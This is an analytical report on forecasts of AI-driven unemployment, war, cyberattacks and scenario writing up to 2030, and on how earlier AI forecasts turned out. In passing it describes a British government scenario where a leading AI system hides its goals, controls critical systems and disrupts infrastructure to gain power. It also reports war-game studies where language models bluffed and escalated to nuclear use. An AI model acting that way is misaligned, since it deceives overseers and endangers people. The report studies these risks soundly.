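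In an early simulation study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models govern eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiations to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some extent, often unpredictably, and tended to get into arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

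Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones have not been more peaceful. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out attacks were rare. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed, and none ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

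This last result shows how much outcomes depend on the designer, who chooses the crisis, the available moves and the time limit. If Rivera's eight countries had each picked one action at random in every turn, any given action, including a nuclear attack, would have come up about four times per game (8 × 14 / 27). Simulated leaders also lose nothing when a fictional city is destroyed. And the models have learned from novels and strategic studies that focus on crises that escalate, because those make better stories. Payne's 95% is therefore not the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear, even if leaders on both sides took advice from AI.

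Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to several OpenAI models from before 2025. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and how the researchers set up the discussion. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. This suggests that such models can't stand in for real leaders, whose characters presumably do matter.

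In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, players act as governments and AI companies. Its organisers reviewed 43 sessions in 2024 and reported that teams often raced one another and that good outcomes nearly always required rivals to cooperate. But players know the session will end that evening and nobody will die, so they can take risks that real leaders would avoid. These studies are a good reason not to let a language model handle a crisis alone, but we can't use them to estimate how likely governments are to go to war.

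### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Sometime between mid-2025 and mid-2026, traders on the play-money market Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. These figures imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. If the risk were also 10% in 2027 and 2030, the chance of an invasion over the four years would be about 34%. This estimate does not deserve much weight, because the traders were not risking real money and the prices are months old. The post, whose author claims no expertise on China, suggests that the 22% might be a bit high.

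The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 experts from its network in November and December 2025. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier. More than 40% expected another world war in the same period. Of those, 43% (about 17% of all respondents) thought it would probably start in Taiwan or the nearby seas.

These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and the same 70% agreement could reflect very different estimates of the risk. If the 70% who agreed thought an invasion was 55% likely and the rest thought it 20% likely, the average probability would be 44.5%. If the two groups instead thought it 90% and 40% likely, the average would be 75%. With the risk spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of an invasion in the first four would be 21% in the first case and 43% in the second.

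Nor do any of these forecasts isolate AI's contribution. An invasion of Taiwan would not even reach level 3 unless another great power, most likely the United States, joined in or more than a million people died. Suppose the chance of an invasion by 2030 is 25%, the chance that it then reaches level 3 is 50%, and the chance that such a war would not have happened without AI is 10%. The chance of an AI-caused international crisis over Taiwan is then

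0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1.25%.

Presenting the 25% as the risk of a war caused by AI would overstate that risk twentyfold. Published forecasts exist only for the first of the three numbers. The third is the hardest to estimate, and if it were 40%, the result would be 5%.

This calculation leaves out the wars that AI could prevent. For example, suppose that without AI, a war over Taiwan would occur in 25 of 100 possible futures. If AI caused a war in four of the other 75 and prevented two of the 25, there would be a war in 27 futures. AI would have caused a war in four futures but raised the overall risk by only two percentage points.

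### How AI could help to keep the peace

The most obvious benefit is better intelligence. AI can sort through satellite images and intercepted messages much faster than people can, so governments could judge one another's strength more accurately and would find it harder to bluff. Pruet and colleagues also think diplomacy could improve if AI becomes superhuman at negotiation and strategy. But accurate information solves only the first of Fearon's two problems. If power really is about to shift, the weaker state could conclude from better intelligence that it has to act now.

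The two governments also share a fear of accidents, since neither would gain if an AI system shut down a power grid or attacked a foreign hospital by mistake. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI".

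The channel still needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says it would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present.

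Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders announced no major breakthrough, and none of the reports from Shenzhen describes a working incident channel. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no date for them (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

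The rivalry over chips continued despite the meeting. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

An incident channel could stop a war that begins with a mistake, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Such a channel would do much less to prevent a war caused by a shift in power. Dario Amodei, in an essay that Qian criticises, wants democracies to make their lead in AI as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. China's government could see a growing American lead as the same kind of shift that made country B attack. To remove that fear, the leading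 country would have to limit how it uses its advantage and let its rival check that it was keeping to those limits. The two governments have so far announced no such limits or checks.

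## Written scenarios of the years to 2030

Forecasters usually ask about unemployment, cyberattacks and war one at a time, but each could set off another. For example, mass lay-offs might bring to power a government that quarrels with its allies, and it might then have to face a crisis over Taiwan without their help. Scenario writers try to follow such chains of events. Government planners usually write several contrasting futures and check whether their plans would work in each. Other authors write one detailed story because they think it is likely, or because they think too few people have considered it.

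### Five futures from the British government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes the planners' approach. The office developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts:

1. The team chose five factors that were both very important for the future of AI and very uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
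2. For each factor it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five choices between two outcomes give 2⁵ = 32 possible futures.
3. It checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that did not make sense together, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five futures they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote each one up as a story.

The experts voted for a varied set of futures, so the five they chose aren't necessarily the most likely. If two of the five include mass unemployment, that doesn't mean mass unemployment has a 40% chance of happening.

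The office rewrote the evidence and the stories for the 2026 edition. It also separated the effect on jobs from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing work to it. The six uncertainties are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, and each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each. The office added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance.

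| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Defenders generally keep up with attackers | Rivalry without serious escalation |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but open-weight models nearly match the best | Significant lay-offs in a few sectors; most people find other work, often for less pay | Attackers outpace defenders; rogue systems cause outages | American and Chinese blocs; conflict in East Asia limits the supply of chips |
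| Augmented Growth | AI can do most tasks of a remote worker | Stable unemployment and rising wages | Defences stop most large threats | Allies share safety standards, but compliance is partial |
| Transformation Economy | The same abilities as in Augmented Growth | Unemployment at recession levels; only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Systems are mostly safe, but serious misuse continues | Other countries depend on American technology |
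| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work | Unemployment above recession levels during a boom | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems | An arms race as tense as the Cold War |

More capable AI doesn't always bring more disruption in these scenarios. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same score for capability, but only the second has mass unemployment. Firms in Augmented Growth keep people involved in most tasks for legal, social and practical reasons, including a shortage of computing power, while firms in Transformation Economy hand whole projects to AI. Open Frontier has weaker AI than either but far more dangerous cyberattacks, partly because users can remove the safeguards from its open-weight models.

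Transformation Economy and Take-Off come closest to a national crisis (level 2), though "recession levels" of unemployment might not reach the 10% threshold. British unemployment peaked at about 12% in 1984 but at only about 8.5% in 2011. None of the five futures describes a war between great powers by 2030, although Open Frontier includes a conflict of unstated size in East Asia. Take-Off's most extreme harms, such as an AI system disrupting infrastructure to gain power, appear only in the outlook to 2040.

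The office doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. It also leaves out any UK government response, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. Reading Transformation Economy as a forecast therefore means assuming that the government would do nothing new as unemployment soared.

A small event can decide how a scenario ends. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In one, "Plateau", the leading company stakes everything on a single enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but people get time to adapt and life in 2029 is fairly good. If it succeeds, the outcome is worse, because a rival soon publishes an equally capable model, hackers strip out its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm shops and local governments.

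### AI that speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a single story with two endings, intended to predict events accurately. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research. With their help, its work on algorithms goes 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast in March, when AI has taken over coding completely. In February 2027, China steals one of the systems. The American president responds by authorising cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

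The events that *AI 2027* describes after 2026 all depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. Without a large speed-up, the stolen system would be an ordinary trade secret and neither government would have much reason to panic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, also treats this feedback loop as the core of the story.

The story allows for bottlenecks. By March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of its best coders, each working 30 times as fast as a person, yet its research goes only four times as fast. Even that is a lot, because automating coding could speed up research fourfold by itself only if coding used to take three-quarters of the time. The fourfold figure also covers only algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. If the other half, which comes from more computing power, continues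 at its old pace, overall progress is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times as fast.

The best evidence for the story is the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR's measurements, reported by the Government Office for Science, show an increase from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, at a success rate of around 50%. This makes it quite believable that AI could take over most coding. It doesn't show how much faster research goes once coding is no longer the bottleneck, and the race with China depends on that speed-up.

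The title also makes the authors sound more confident about the date than they were. When they published the story, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even if its probability is only 15% or 20%. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave 2030 as his median for AI that outperforms the best human coders.

### A recession caused by successful AI

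Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) takes the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028. US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak in October 2026. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. The chain runs as follows:

1. Coding tools become so good that companies can build their own software or demand large discounts from suppliers.
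2. Software firms lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, which costs the software firms more sales, because they charge for each employee who uses the product.
3. AI shopping agents find the cheapest offer every time, so delivery apps, estate agents and card companies lose income too.
4. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs and push down wages there. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber.
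5. People spend less, firms cut more jobs to protect their profits, and borrowers who once looked safe struggle to pay their mortgages.

Citrini Research calls this a loop with "no natural brake". Some evidence supports the lay-offs in steps 2 and 4. The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, reports that the payments company Block cut 40% of its staff in one round and attributed the cuts to AI. It also reports that South Korean employment in professional, scientific and technical services fell by 98,000 in the year to January, the steepest fall since the series began in 2013. But in mid-2026 American payroll data still showed slight growth across all ages in jobs highly exposed to AI, so any lay-offs had not yet spread throughout the office workforce.

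The weakest point is the step from lost wages to a collapse in total spending. In one of Citrini's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. The employees lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if these people spend or invest less of the money than the employees did. If the employees spent 90 cents of every dollar and the new recipients spend or invest 60, the economy loses $9 million of demand:

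$30 million × (0.90 − 0.60) = $9 million.

That would hurt, and wealthy shareholders tend to save more of any extra income. But a central bank can cut interest rates and a government can send people money, so the loop would continue only if those measures also failed. Linas makes a similar objection in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, arguing that the scenario requires change at 10 to 12 times the pace of any precedent while every force that normally limits a slump fails at once.

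Mortgages are a further weak point. A homeowner who loses their job while owing $300,000 on a $500,000 house can sell it and repay the bank, unless its price has fallen by more than 40%. Banks would therefore suffer widespread losses only if both house prices and incomes fell severely.

The memo's figure of 10.2% unemployment by June 2028 is less far-fetched than it looks, because unemployment would have to rise only slightly faster than it did in the Great Recession. But the memo ends just as unemployment passes the threshold for a national crisis, so it doesn't show whether the rate stays above it.

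Shares fell in the week after the story appeared, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called this perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Linas reports that KKR, an investment firm, fell 9%. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal based on current economic data. The economist Paul Krugman likened the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion (*When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*). The fall shows that investors were nervous, but it is not evidence that the story is right.

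### The case for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a much calmer future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they divide the spread of a technology into three stages: invention (a better language model), innovation (a legal research tool built on it) and diffusion (most law firms reorganising their work around the tool). Diffusion takes by far the longest. Narayanan writes in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that the transformative effects unfold "over decades".

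If they are right about diffusion, mass unemployment by 2030 is very unlikely however capable the models become. The American business survey fits their view quite well. If the share of firms using AI kept growing at its recent pace, it would still be just under half at the end of 2030. Individuals have adopted AI much faster. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. But a law firm needs years to change how it trains staff, bills clients and checks work, even if its lawyers can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

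oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Factories adopted electric motors slowly, but the motors did not meanwhile learn to redesign the factory. If AI systems become able to do the reorganising themselves, past rates of diffusion will be a poor guide. Nobody has shown that they can do this across a whole company, so for the next four years the historical pattern still deserves considerable weight.

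Slow adoption of AI protects jobs more than it protects anything else. A criminal group can use AI to attack a hospital next week, even if the hospital needs ten years to adopt AI safely. Governments can start an arms race over weapons nobody has built yet. Slow adoption would also make a crash in AI shares more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to foresee every social effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that AI companions and their harms surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people expected had not happened.

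### Several stresses at once

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote a blog essay in July 2026 about how AI could turn out badly, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory). He considers misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, but doubts that some of these would cause a disaster by themselves. He thinks AI will probably end up helping defenders more than hackers, and that democratic governments would have to respond if most voters suffered economically. If things do go badly, his guess is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine.

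Barak sketches one way this could happen. People blame AI for job losses and block data centres, so computing power runs short and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to national security and the companies' own research. China responds with a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

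The last step is the hardest to believe, because it requires a government to risk nuclear retaliation. The earlier steps are much more ordinary, and several of them could cause serious trouble even without a war. Barak thinks things will more likely than not go well, and his "2030" could also mean 2035 or 2040.

A combination of problems can be worse than its parts because one problem can make another more likely. If a deep recession and a crippling cyberattack each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a recession raises the chance of the attack to 40%, perhaps because companies have dismissed their security staff, the chance of both is 4%. One problem can also make another more damaging. In his account of interacting harms, Bales cites the WannaCry attack of 2017, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A rich country can easily absorb that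 sum, but the same attack would do more harm to a health service that had just lost staff to budget cuts.

Stresses can also weaken one another, which writers of gloomy scenarios tend to forget. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two accounts of gradual decline because every feedback in them makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people organise, vote and refuse to cooperate. In Barak's story, the campaign against data centres would slow the spread of AI, which should also slow the job losses that started the campaign.

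Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Citrini's memo was a small example, since it moved share prices without any new lay-offs.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

A story with more detail can't be more likely than the same story with less, because everything in the shorter version must also happen in the longer one:

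P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People often judge the longer version more likely anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the first group's. The break was easier to imagine when the invasion provided a reason for it.

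Citrini's memo can have the same effect. Suppose, for illustration, that white-collar lay-offs have a 20% chance of spreading through the economy by 2028, that spending would then have a 30% chance of collapsing, and that prime mortgages would then have a 30% chance of failing. The chance of lay-offs followed by a collapse in spending is 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Adding the mortgage failures makes the story more frightening but lowers its chance to 6% × 0.30 = 1.8%.

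The opposite mistake is to reject an outcome because one story about it is improbable. Unemployment could also pass 10% after a crash in AI shares or a war over Taiwan. If the full Citrini story has a 1.8% chance, the chance of a national crisis is at least 1.8%, and other possible causes raise it further. Evidence that prime mortgages are safe would refute the memo's last step but would show little about unemployment.

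Barak's "hot mess", by contrast, is a catch-all that covers a huge number of combinations, so it can easily be the most likely bad outcome even though his own example is very improbable. The British scenarios are improbable in the same way as his example. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the future will almost certainly not match any of the five chosen ones exactly. The Government Office for Science accepts this and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios.

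### What a story can add to a forecast

An improbable story can still be useful if it helps planners see a problem they would miss by considering each question separately. Transformation Economy describes how unemployment increases welfare spending and reduces the income tax that pays for it. Suppose a country has 100 workers who each pay £10,000 in tax and five unemployed people who each receive £20,000. After paying benefits, the government has £900,000 left. If ten workers lose their jobs, tax revenue falls to £900,000 and benefits rise to £300,000, which leaves £600,000. A 10% fall in employment has cut the money for everything else by a third, at a time when the government may need it for retraining or repairs after a cyberattack.

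Stories can also show when a remedy for one danger worsens another. In Barak's example, the government restricts AI models to stop terrorists, and the secrecy that follows frightens China into a race. Separate survey questions about terrorism and war would not reveal this connection. The restriction might still be worth having, but a government that had worked through the story could announce it together with inspections or talks with China.

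*AI 2027* defends its approach by comparing it to military war games. Armed forces learn from playing through a war over Taiwan, even though nobody can predict how one would go. The paper also argues that a concrete story is easier to check later than a vague warning.

Planners can get both benefits by turning the most important link in a story into a forecasting question. For Citrini's memo, they could ask a conditional question, such as whether American consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, will fall over any 12 months in which employment in highly exposed jobs drops by at least 5%. Two economists who disagree about whether AI will cause mass lay-offs could both answer it, and their answers would show whether they also disagree about how lay-offs would affect spending.

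## How earlier forecasts turned out

Some public forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sums up the record by saying that AI models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. If he is right, many forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effect on society. Someone who corrected for both errors would expect very capable AI in 2030 and not much upheaval.

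### What AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four results AI went on to achieve:

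| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The averages are 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. These four misses are big but probably not independent, since they all result from the rapid improvement of language models after 2022. The participants were not sceptical about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

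Experts were still underestimating AI progress three years later. In late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The error looks smaller when counted in problems, but the median expert had still expected AI to take five years to reach 33%.

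One bad input can cause an error of this kind. An older model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when advanced AI would arrive, based on the computing power it would need. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, her figures for spending and chip prices were close. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243.

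Individual enthusiasts, by contrast, have often overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. It also lists two other forecasters who were wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and the other offered to bet up to $100,000 on human-level AI by the end of 2025.

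### *AI 2027*, graded by the people who wrote it

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has happened. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, compared its predictions for 2025 with events and expressed the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's. If an improvement takes 12 months in the scenario and 16 in reality, the pace is 12/16, or 75%.

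AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, but individual measures vary widely. AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's market value took about six months to grow from $300 billion to $500 billion, rather than the predicted two. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

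The overall figure depends on how one averages these. The group averaged by category, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace in the group's central model from April 2025, but at 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph the group had published.

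Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now uses about 75%. Some of the rise may come from the group dropping its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress was among the slowest relative to the forecast. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story.

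Forecasters rarely publish a grade like this, and these ones included a spreadsheet that others can check. However, they graded themselves and chose the measures and the weights. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)), so the grade is still informative about more than an extreme case. A forecaster who seemed wildly aggressive in 2025 was therefore too fast by perhaps a quarter or a third, which is a much smaller error than giving a 2.3% chance to something that happens.

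The political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, China has merged its AI companies' work into one national effort by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project says this does not seem to have happened. The group says its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although it wonders whether it chose a poor measure.

Kokotajlo's earlier record shows the same split. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not come, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. (Its writer is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, so he is a friendly judge.)

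### Asking the same people about both

Comparing one group's forecasts of AI's abilities with another group's forecasts of its effects could just reveal that the groups differ. A survey by the AI Digest avoids this, because the same 421 people forecast both for the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

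| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
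| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were roughly right about AI's abilities and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three, which fits the idea of opposite errors. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, and revenue is surely an effect on society, since it measures what people and companies will pay to use AI. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of this underestimate. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

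The measure of public concern is also strict, because someone can be very worried about AI and still tell a pollster that the cost of living is the country's biggest problem. In the Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, so forecasters were right if they predicted widespread worry but wrong if they predicted that it would displace other worries.

### Amodei's warning about unemployment

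The best-known forecast of social disruption is Dario Amodei's, from an interview published on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as warning that half of junior office jobs could disappear and that AI could "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". In his own words, Amodei described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this one very possible scenario in his mind.

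US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026), slightly lower than when he spoke. Hidden unemployment doesn't change the picture much. In IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), the number of people outside the labour force who want a job is 5.5 million, down by 547,000 in a month. If they all counted as unemployed, the rate would be

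(6.9 + 5.5) / (170.5 + 5.5) = 7.0%.

The forecast could still come true, because the five years from the interview end on 28 May 2030. Unemployment would have to rise by six points in 42 months, and it has previously risen almost that much in half the time. Even a brief spike would be enough. If unemployment first reached 10% in April 2030, Amodei would be right, but it could not then stay above 10% for a year before the end of 2030, so it would not amount to a national crisis by that measure in time.

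The forecast is hard to score partly because it says "could". Readers who take that to mean 50% will draw the opposite conclusion from the same result as readers who take it to mean 5%. Turchin's forecast of "growing instability" has a similar problem. Amodei also gave the same window of one to five years in a television interview that November (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*), which would move the deadline to November 2030. If each repetition reset the deadline, a warning repeated every few months would never expire, so it is fairest to hold him to the original date.

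Amodei's emphasis has also changed. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill the worker's whole day. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Meanwhile, his company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. Both men could be right, but the rise Amodei forecasts would then have to happen in the almost three years left in his window.

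### The 47% of jobs at risk

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated, in *The Future of Employment*, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine features of each occupation, such as the manual dexterity, originality and persuasion it requires. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

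Frey and Osborne wrote that automation might be possible "perhaps over the next decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs it would eliminate. Many people nevertheless read their paper as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and have nearly 160 million now. This growth refutes the popular reading but not the paper, because a company may keep a worker whom a machine could replace, and employment can grow in one occupation while it shrinks in another.

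The estimate also treated each occupation as a single unit, although people with the same job title can do different work. One bookkeeper may spend half the week talking to clients, for example, while another does not. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to test than their total, and it went wrong in one important way, partly because they underestimated what AI would be able to do. They considered originality and social skill the main obstacles to automation, so they gave telemarketers a 99% probability of being automated and developers of software applications about 4%. Software developers are now in the group most exposed to AI in the American payroll data.

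### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people feared that convincing fake videos and recordings would decide some of them. Respondents to a World Economic Forum survey ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. In January an automated phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won easily.

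Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, later counted only 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together. They found no sign that these changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and for most of the rest, a forger could have cheaply produced something just as misleading without AI.

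Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, and mentioned AI among the improper campaign methods. The intelligence reports behind the decision dealt mostly with coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. So an online campaign did disrupt a national election that year, but deepfakes seem to have had little to do with it.

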